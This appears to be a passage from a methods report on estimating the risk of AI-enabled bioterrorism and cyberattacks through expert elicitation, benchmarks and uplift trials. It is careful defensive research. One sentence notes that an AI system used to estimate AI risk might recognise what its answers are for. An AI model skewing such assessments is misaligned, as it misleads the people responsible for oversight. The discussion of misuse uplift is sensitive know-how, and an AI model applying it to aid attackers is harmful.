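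Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability by early 2026. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% in this scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

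The median specialist put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required gene synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two safeguards would remove almost 90% of the risk added by AI.

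These answers suggest that the specialists infer a great deal from test scores. Their median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario in which half of all non-experts can make a virus and 1.5% for one in which AI does well on a written test. With only 46 respondents, the two figures are too close to rank, but the virus-making scenario should be much more dangerous than the test scenario.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025. Superforecasters had no advantage, since both groups expected the capabilities that raise risk to arrive in about 2030.

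Other tests of the same models gave similar results. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best score more than quadrupled over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

An error about timing can make a risk estimate badly wrong even if the biology behind it is sound. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 1.5% if AI matches the team by early 2026 and 0.24% if it doesn't, and gives AI a 5% chance of matching it. The expert's overall estimate is then about 0.3% (0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%). If the expert learns that AI has matched the team, the estimate should rise to 1.5%, five times the original. Modellers can avoid this problem by asking biologists for the risk at each level of AI capability and using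 tests to find the current level.

### A trial in which AI helped less than expected

That summer, o3 was one of the models available to beginners in a laboratory trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Righetti, whose bioterrorism model includes a hypothetical trial much like this one, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

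Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no one taught them any biology. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a low-risk virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Righetti supposes a gain of ten points in his AI case, so these models would probably have failed his test, although his test involves influenza and lasts three months.

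AI looked more useful on the smaller steps. In the cell task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is some evidence of a modest benefit, and it makes a very large one unlikely.

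Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they came in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows their median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks, and the rates the trial team assumed when choosing the sample size.

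| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the results, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, which is 4.5 times the true rate. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. These increases are ratios of median forecasts, so they only roughly reflect what any individual believed, but they suggest that the superforecasters were much better at predicting the baseline and no better at predicting how much AI would help.

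This is awkward for a modelling team, because virologists would normally estimate the baseline for laboratory success. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never used a pipette, so people who teach beginners may be a better source for that part of the estimate.

The differences between the groups are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else and found no significant difference in their forecasts for the group with AI (p = 0.065) or the group without (p = 0.179). The differences between superforecasters and the two groups of experts were not significant either (p = 0.239 and 0.727). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups' medians stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples, so the true order could be different.

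A ranking of individuals gives stronger evidence. Across 12 questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups were equally accurate, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues call their cut-off arbitrary, and all 12 questions concern a single trial with a surprising result.

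The same respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey, although o3 had by then met the condition under which the earlier specialists put the chance at 1.5%. The new respondents may not have known about o3's result, or may have thought it was weak evidence about real attacks.

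Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned how the trial had turned out and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Based on their answers, it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without.

The small revision is reasonable if beginners account for little of the risk. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for novices is probably the wrong thing to measure when the concern is humanity's survival. In Righetti's model, about 70% of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates in biology. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it gives no direct evidence about how much AI would help them.

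### Developers who misjudged their own work

Specialists can misjudge how much AI helps them, even when they use it themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or prohibit the use of AI.

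The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while 54 machine learning experts predicted a cut of 38% and 34 economists predicted 39%. Instead, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The machine learning experts' knowledge of AI gave them no advantage over the developers, who knew the work. The developers could also tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. They seem to have understood the baseline well but misjudged the direction of uplift. The virologists had a harder baseline to estimate, because they were predicting the success of strangers with far less training.

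The slowdown may not apply to other programmers, because these developers already knew their large, complicated projects very well, which left AI less room to help. Becker and colleagues think AI could still speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

Later evidence suggests AI now saves developers time, but how much is uncertain. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

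METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part withheld some tasks for the same reason, probably ones where AI would have helped a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to attract people who would rather use AI.

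Self-reports avoid this problem, but people may exaggerate. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the first trial measured a slowdown in a period that included March 2025. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about that trial.

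Estimates from records vary even more. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven staff members, and treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, from which Kwa (2026) infers that AI more than doubled its researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. A modelling team therefore has good reason to think the 19% slowdown is out of date, but has no reliable number to replace it.

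### Why test scores and practical help diverged

The VCT measures how well an AI model answers questions written by experts. Uplift depends on what a beginner thinks to ask, whether they notice a wrong answer, and whether they can carry out a right one. A model can improve quickly on the test while people still lose much of the benefit at these steps.

Out-of-date experience could explain why specialists expected too little of AI on the test. If the best VCT score rose fourfold at a steady rate over the 29 months that Justen covers, it doubled every 14 or 15 months. Someone whose impression of AI was a year old would have pictured a score little more than half the current one. Out-of-date experience can't explain the errors about the laboratory trial, though, because those forecasters knew they were predicting the effect of mid-2025 models.

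Users seem to lose some of the benefit of AI before they begin laboratory work. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) reports that, on biology tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But the AI models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although judging whether cells look healthy is partly a visual skill.

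Biologists often point to tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But more than half of the people without AI completed the cell task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The DNA task was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it.

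Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later studied the participants' conversations with AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This matters for forecasts because developers can correct bad advice by improving a model, while beginners may gain manual skill only through practice.

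The forecasters may also have underestimated how hard it is to succeed at three tasks in a row. If the tasks were independent, the virologists' forecast of 30% would imply a success rate of about 67% on each (0.67³ ≈ 0.30). The actual rates without AI were 55%, 18% and 12%. Asking about each task separately would have given the experts a better chance to notice that the last two were too hard for most beginners.

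### What the evidence of 2026 changes

AI models have continued to improve on the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 models. But Beam still got almost half the questions wrong, and a beginner may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the models in the trial, including on the DNA task. This weakens the case for applying the trial's AI result to current systems. It doesn't show how many more beginners would succeed, since they would still have to ask for the advice and carry it out.

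AI agents also struggle with the decisions that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge to do so. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking, but a beginner wouldn't know one was needed. The evidence is preliminary, because a company designed the test and ran each agent only once per task.

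OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another benchmark, with 100 routine tasks, partly because older benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. So the gap between knowledge and practical help seems to persist, even if it is smaller than in 2025.

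No one appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the first result, Parry and colleagues' respondents gave a median forecast of 7% success with AI for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those forecasts could easily be too low, because the respondents had just seen a disappointing result and answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how often bad advice had contributed to it.

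For now, a modelling team can use the 6.6% success rate without AI as evidence for a beginner's baseline, because newer models don't change what people can do without them. The team should treat the 5.2% rate with AI as a dated result from a small sample, and give the uplift node a range wide enough to include a substantial improvement.

### Screening and briefing domain experts

A briefing can change experts' answers. When Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. That isn't evidence that the new estimates were more accurate, so the team should keep each expert's answers from before the briefing. The following routine takes about half a day per expert:

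1. **Ask about recent use of AI.** The expert lists the models he or she has used in the past three months, and for what. Someone with no recent experience can still estimate baselines, but shouldn't estimate uplift before completing the fourth step.
2. **Ask about beginners.** The team asks when the expert last taught someone with no experience, and how many of the last ten learners could work alone after two months. If the expert has no idea, the team should find an instructor to help with the baseline.
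3. **Ask for a few predictions.** The expert guesses some results that the team already has, such as a recent VCT score and the success rates in the laboratory trial. An expert who guesses too low on the test and too high on the trial has made the same two errors as the specialists in the surveys, and the team can discuss both.
4. **Arrange a demonstration.** The expert spends an hour with the AI system that the node describes, under the safeguards on the interface sheet, and asks about a harmless problem with a known answer. He or she then watches a beginner use the same system on the same problem.
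5. **Provide one page of results.** It gives test scores and practical trials side by side, with the date, the models and the human score for each. Test scores alone could push estimates of uplift too high, and the 2025 trial alone could push them too low.
6. **Separate the questions.** The expert estimates the baseline first, then the success rate at each stated level of AI capability. The team doesn't ask biologists when AI will reach a given level.
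7. **Date the answers.** The team records which models the expert had in mind, and asks again after a major new release or a new trial.

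## Estimating nodes that need both AI and domain knowledge

Some uplift questions stay hard even for a well-briefed expert. Suppose a risk model includes the chance that a criminal group, already inside a company's network, gets its malware to work there with help from an AI system that can solve a given benchmark task. A security expert knows how often such groups fail, and why, but may not know what else a system can do if it can solve that task. Someone who tests AI systems knows more about what the system can do, but may not know how often or why the groups fail. The chance is a joint node because it depends on whether the system is good at the steps where these groups usually fail.

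Suppose two groups each succeed 25% of the time without AI. One writes working malware half the time and keeps it hidden from defenders half the time. The other writes it 90% of the time but keeps it hidden only 28% of the time. An AI system that raises anyone's chance of writing working malware to 90% would raise the first group's success rate to 45% and leave the second's unchanged. An expert who knew only the baseline and the system's test scores couldn't tell these cases apart.

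### A pilot in which two groups disagreed

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put a question like this to security experts in a pilot for SaferAI. In their scenario, criminals send carefully targeted emails to get into the network of a large American company. The question covers only the next step, creating and deploying malware. The experts had to assume that the criminals could use the AI system's full abilities, so they didn't have to judge how well its safeguards worked. They also received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

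The pilot used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, to describe AI capability. Each puzzle comes with the time the fastest human team took to solve it, a rough measure of difficulty. The pilot used five of the puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the AI system could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success.

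The team invited 20 people. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. They worked in two separate groups during a two-hour online workshop. For each puzzle, they had 15 minutes to read a description, give an estimate, discuss it and revise it. The team later excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The table gives the average final answers of the five experts for whom the paper reports a full set.

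| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

In the last row, group A's answers imply that AI nearly triples the criminals' success rate, and group B's imply that it raises the rate by half. The average of all five answers is 58%, but nobody gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

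Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, and that a system able to solve hard puzzles would make up for this. It also considered the harder puzzles close to real malware development. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to handle many connected ones, and that few people know how to get good work out of an AI system. The experts had the same information about the puzzles but disagreed about how far success on them carries over to real attacks.

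Because the groups met separately, each heard mainly one of these arguments. By the last puzzle, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a task was to how closely it resembled a real network. But among the five, group A's members had given higher answers to the first puzzle before any discussion (27% to 35%, against 25% to 25.5% for group B's), so some of the gap may come from who happened to be in each group.

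The experts also asked what defences the company had, how good the criminals were at using AI, how long they had, and whether the system could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Different answers would justify different estimates. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't help, and that researchers should test AI on tasks closer to the steps in the risk model.

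### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI built nine risk models in its larger cyber study but used a human panel for only one, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. In this scenario, a moderately capable criminal group breaks in through software exposed to the internet, encrypts the company's files and threatens to publish stolen data.

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. They rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or because another AI system graded the answers. They kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. They assigned one of the two benchmarks to each factor in the model, mainly using Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting flaws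 in working systems. Five tasks from each benchmark served as the five levels of AI capability.

BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A security expert then ranked some of the tasks independently as a check.

The team invited 43 people who had a track record in cybersecurity or had taken part in similar studies. Nine accepted (21%), compared with 55% for the two-hour pilot. The invitation lists were different, but much of the gap is probably due to the 50 estimates each expert had to make. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed the results in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then estimated everything again. These stages follow the IDEA protocol, a standard procedure for group elicitation.

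The experts differed widely in how much they widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group. An expert who disagrees with eight well-informed colleagues and has no special information has a reason to be less sure, so the team calculated, for each expert, the rank correlation between the width of each range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's ranges were always wider when the best guess was further from the average, and 0 means that there was no such tendency. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it.

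This correlation is useful for choosing which answers to discuss, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a confident outlier could be right and the rest of the group wrong. A team that copies the method should calculate it separately for probabilities and for quantities such as losses in dollars. Otherwise the dollar figures will have both the widest ranges and the largest distances, and the correlation will look high whether or not the expert thought about disagreement.

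The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This gap widened as the benchmark task got harder, because the spread on quantities grew while the spread on probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but the number of attackers also depends on how criminals respond to a new opportunity, and a technical benchmark provides little evidence about that.

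One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, although the question was about attackers with AI help. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have thought it was wrong. Suppose the baseline is 30 attackers, and an expert who believes the true number is 5 expects AI to double it. The expert answers 10. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers by two-thirds, although the expert expected an increase. If the team had asked for the expert's own baseline, it could have applied the doubling to 30 and got 60, or rechecked the basis for the 30.

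### When the benchmark task doesn't fit the step

SaferAI's researchers have since acknowledged that some experts considered a benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step they had to judge. This is unsurprising for some factors, since neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access). An expert who sees no connection between the task and the step can only guess how capable the system is in general, and then guess how much such a system would help an attacker.

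The method depends on that first guess even when the task is relevant. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues tell experts to infer what broader abilities a system would have if it could solve the task, instead of considering only the skills the task requires. That is a question about AI, and security experts may answer it very differently.

The methodology paper settles one of the pilot's ambiguities by defining "can solve" to mean that a system succeeds at a task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails on anything harder. But the cyber model sets its capability level by the hardest task a system completes in a single try. A system that solves a task 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, and the model would then apply estimates the experts made for a much more reliable system. The team can avoid this by running each task perhaps 20 times and applying the experts'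 threshold to the results.

Real systems also don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty, but the experts imagine a system that can do every task up to a certain one and almost nothing harder. The team then has to decide which imagined system is closest to the real one.

GovAI's researchers start from a different kind of evidence, a hypothetical result from a benchmark or an uplift trial, and estimate the risk that would follow. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) does this for programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Murray and colleagues group it with Righetti's bioterrorism study because both use this method. An imagined trial can resemble the attack step much more closely than a puzzle does. If it measures how many people complete the step with and without AI, experts no longer have to translate puzzle scores into practical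 help, but they still have to judge whether real attackers would do as well as the participants.

Trials can't replace benchmarks in every case, because nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers, and trials measure only systems that already exist. With benchmarks, a team can at least ask about a hypothetical system that could solve tasks that today's systems can't.

### Four ways to fill a joint node

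| Who answers | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People who know both fields | Up to a month of part-time work for one model, from people who are hard to find | The panel is small, and the same people turn up in every study |
| Mixed pairs of an AI tester and a domain expert | Two people's time for every answer | One partner defers to the other |
| Domain experts after a briefing on AI | About half a day more per expert | The briefing pushes everyone's answers in the same direction |
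| Separate panels for an AI part and a domain part | A second panel and another interface variable | The link between the parts still needs both kinds of knowledge |

Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought that meaningful estimates required people who know both fields, though such people are rare. This is the opinion of people who build and study risk models, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives on questions with known answers. The shortage may ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect a practical understanding of AI to become more common among specialists.

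Few experts currently have both kinds of knowledge, so evidence from different studies is less independent than it looks. Three of the pilot's named participants are also co-authors of the larger cyber study. If two studies agree, a modelling team should check how many experts they share before becoming more confident. People who choose to work on AI and security may also be more inclined than their colleagues to think AI matters to attackers.

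A domain expert and an AI tester can work as a pair to cover both fields when nobody knows both. The partners first write down separate estimates. The domain expert then lists what stops attackers at this step, and the AI tester explains what the system could do about each obstacle, with a harmless demonstration where possible. Finally, each partner gives a new estimate without seeing the other's. If the domain expert's new estimate always matches the AI tester's first one, the pair has given the team only one independent opinion. Neither of SaferAI's studies used pairs, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than results. Fifty estimates would take a lot of both partners' time, so the team should save pairs for the few nodes that need both kinds of knowledge and affect the result most.

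Briefed domain experts are the easiest to recruit, but a written description alone prepares them poorly. The pilot's experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and give a first estimate, and two of the seven experts misunderstood the question. A longer briefing could sway the whole panel in the same direction, because everybody sees the same examples. The team can test for this by showing half of the panel a demonstration in which the AI system does well and the other half one in which it does poorly. If the two halves then give very different estimates, the estimates reflect the briefing more than the node, and the team should show each half the other demonstration and ask again.

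The remaining option is to split the node. For the malware example, AI testers could estimate the chance that the group gets a working solution to its main technical problem from the system, and a security panel could estimate the success rate with and without such a solution. If the answers are 60%, 50% and 25%, the result is:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

The security panel has to estimate success separately for criminal groups that get a working solution and those that don't. Groups that get one are probably already more skilled, so they might succeed 65% of the time and the others only 14%. If 60% of groups get a working solution, the overall success rate is about 45%. That 60% depends partly on how well criminals use AI systems, which the pilot's groups disagreed about. The team may be able to measure this by having people with similar skills use the system on a practice network.

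A sensible order is to separate out whatever AI testers or domain experts can estimate alone, then look for about five people who know both fields to estimate the rest. If the team can't find that many, it can use mixed pairs for the nodes that matter most and briefed domain experts for the others.

### Language models in place of experts

SaferAI's team couldn't find or afford enough experts for the other eight cyber models, so it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary security specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

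Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the nine human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Together, these differences made the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated one in some cases. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task, which makes no sense if a system that can do the harder task can also do all the easier ones.

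The simulated and real experts gave similar probabilities, but that doesn't establish that either group was right. In an earlier test, the simulated experts came close to the more cautious of two human groups, and nobody knows which human group was nearer the truth. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than real experts did, perhaps because one AI model wrote all their answers. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI systems is somewhat circular, particularly if a capable system could recognise what its answers were for.

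A team can still use simulated experts to test its questions. If five of them interpret a question in three different ways, human experts may well do the same, and rewording it at that stage takes almost no effort. For joint nodes, there is too little evidence to justify replacing human experts with simulated ones.

### A question template

The template below keeps SaferAI's basic question but settles the points that the pilot's experts had to ask about:

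> Suppose that [type of group] has [amount of experience] with AI systems and unrestricted use of one that solves [task] and all easier tasks on the list at least nine times out of ten, but usually fails on harder ones. Of 100 attempts by such a group that have already [completed the previous step], how many would [reach an observable result] within [time] against [level of defence]?

For the pilot's node, the group might be criminals who have just got into a large company's network, and the observable result might be that their malware is still running a week after they install it. The time could be 30 days, the defence a full-time security team, and the experience a year of everyday use.

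Each expert then answers four more questions, the first two before seeing anything about the AI system:

1. Without AI, we estimate that [number] of the 100 would succeed. What is your own estimate?
2. What stops the attempts that fail?
3. Which of these obstacles would the AI system help with, and what makes you think so?
4. What are the lowest and highest plausible numbers with AI, what is your best guess, and how sure are you that the true number lies between the two limits?

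The order of the tasks matters too. The pilot went from the easiest task to the hardest, and some experts said they felt pushed to raise their answer each time. The team can start half of the panel with the hardest task and compare the two halves' answers. Once the experts have answered for every level, they should see all their answers side by side and correct any that are inconsistent with the rest.

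### Signs of a failed answer

Experts' written reasons are often more informative than their numbers. One expert in the pilot gave 60% for the second-hardest puzzle because it looked very impressive, but admitted to not understanding every stage of it. Another gave 70% for the hardest, but worried that being bad at the programming language involved might have made the estimate too high. Both were partly judging how hard they would find the puzzle themselves, when the question was how much the system would help a criminal. To give a usable reason, an expert has to name an obstacle that attackers face and explain how the system would get them past it.

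A large change after a discussion usually means the expert had misread the question. In the pilot, one expert's answer for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30% within minutes. The team should ask what changed, because an expert who is only giving way to the group, rather than learning something new, usually can't explain the change.

The team should check any answer that falls as the AI system gets better. One expert gave 45% for the 42-minute puzzle but 40% for the two-hour one, reasoning that the longer puzzle was more tedious and took less creativity. That may well be true, but the expert had compared two tasks instead of two systems. A system whose limit is the two-hour puzzle should also be able to solve the shorter one, so it can't be less useful to the criminals. The team should repeat the question with the full list of tasks that each system can solve. If the expert still thinks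 the longer puzzle is easier for an AI system, the team should reconsider the ranking.

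## Choosing experts on attackers' intentions and the conduct of states

Most of the nodes so far concern what attackers could do with help from AI. A risk model also has to estimate what they will do: how many people try to cause mass harm, which targets they pick, and whether a government builds or uses a weapon. These nodes are harder to estimate because attackers look for weak defences, change their plans when a defence improves, and hide what they are doing.

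Attackers' choices also depend on other nodes in the risk model. Righetti points out that someone who expects a biological weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to start than someone who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. The success rate can also depend on attackers' choices. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some minimum. A patient attacker sets a high minimum, waits longer and succeeds more often. With AI, such an attacker could wait for a better model. A panel therefore can't estimate the success rate of attacks without assuming something about how patient attackers are.

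### The dispute over terrorists' probabilities

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security finished a computer model that compared the risk from 28 biological agents. The model represented an attack as a tree of possible events, and specialists supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the model in 2008 and recommended against using it. The council found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity. Its more basic objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, which suits natural disasters but not people who watch the defences and respond. The council argued that experts should supply inputs, such as terrorists' resources and the technology available to them, and that the chance of terrorists choosing a particular course should be a result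 of the analysis.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the use of expert probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows, whether it concerns terrorists or machines. They considered expected losses a useful first measure of risk. Defenders of this approach also consider intelligence agencies one of the best available sources on terrorists, though the agencies' knowledge is incomplete.

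Brown and Cox replied with examples in which the estimate changes the risk. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. The third attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, so any ranking would turn out to be right.

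Ezell responded that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he hadn't refuted any of their examples. They also argued that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts don't.

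The examples about rankings apply only if attackers read the estimates, and a team can partly prevent this by keeping the estimates private. Attackers who respond to the defences themselves are a more common problem.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

Suppose criminals make 100 attacks a year on either banks or manufacturers. An attack on a bank succeeds 20% of the time and brings in $10 million, so it is worth $2 million on average. An attack on a manufacturer succeeds half the time and brings in $3.6 million, so it is worth $1.8 million. The criminals choose banks, which lose $200 million a year.

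The banks then improve their security, and the success rate falls to 8%. If the model has a fixed probability for the choice of target, it predicts that losses will fall to $80 million. But an attack on a bank is now worth $0.8 million, so the criminals switch to manufacturers, and losses fall only to $180 million.

Real attackers don't always choose the best target. A common compromise is to make better options more likely without making them certain:

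P(target i) = e^(λuᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(λuⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the value of target i to the attacker, and λ measures how reliably attackers choose the more valuable target. If λ is zero, they choose at random. The table uses a λ of 2, with values in millions of dollars.

| How the model treats the choice | Annual loss before | Annual loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals always attack banks | $200 million | $80 million | 60% |
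| Criminals always choose the better target | $200 million | $180 million | 10% |
| Criminals usually choose the better target | $192 million | $168 million | 12% |

This approach still needs experts, but they answer different questions. A security panel estimates the success rates, and people who study criminal groups estimate what attackers want and how carefully they choose. For terrorists, whose aims may be publicity or revenge, the values are much harder to specify. Righetti notes that many sources describe terrorists as poor strategists, so a model that assumes they always choose well could also mislead.

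Attackers may also learn something before they act. Brown and Cox give an example with two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defences. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he uses B when it will and tries A when it won't. The expected deaths are:

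| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker investigates B first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| All spent on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker will choose B spends everything on B. If the attacker can investigate, splitting the money saves 36,000 more lives. But an expert who knew about the investigation would give B a 60% chance and A a 40% chance, and these probabilities lead to the right decision. So the team can still use expert probabilities, but it has to ask what the attacker could learn before attacking.

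If the attacker can investigate both plans, he calls off the attack when neither will work, so the chance of an attack falls to 72%. But every attack he launches succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% if he can investigate neither. Brown and Cox also say that the risk is lowest when he can investigate both, because he may call off the attack, but this considers only attempts. A panel that reported only the number of attempts would miss the rise in successful attacks.

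Historical data can mislead for a similar reason. In another of their examples, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks 11%, which suggests that A is the greater danger. But skilled attackers made most of the A attacks and unskilled attackers most of the B attacks:

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
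| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

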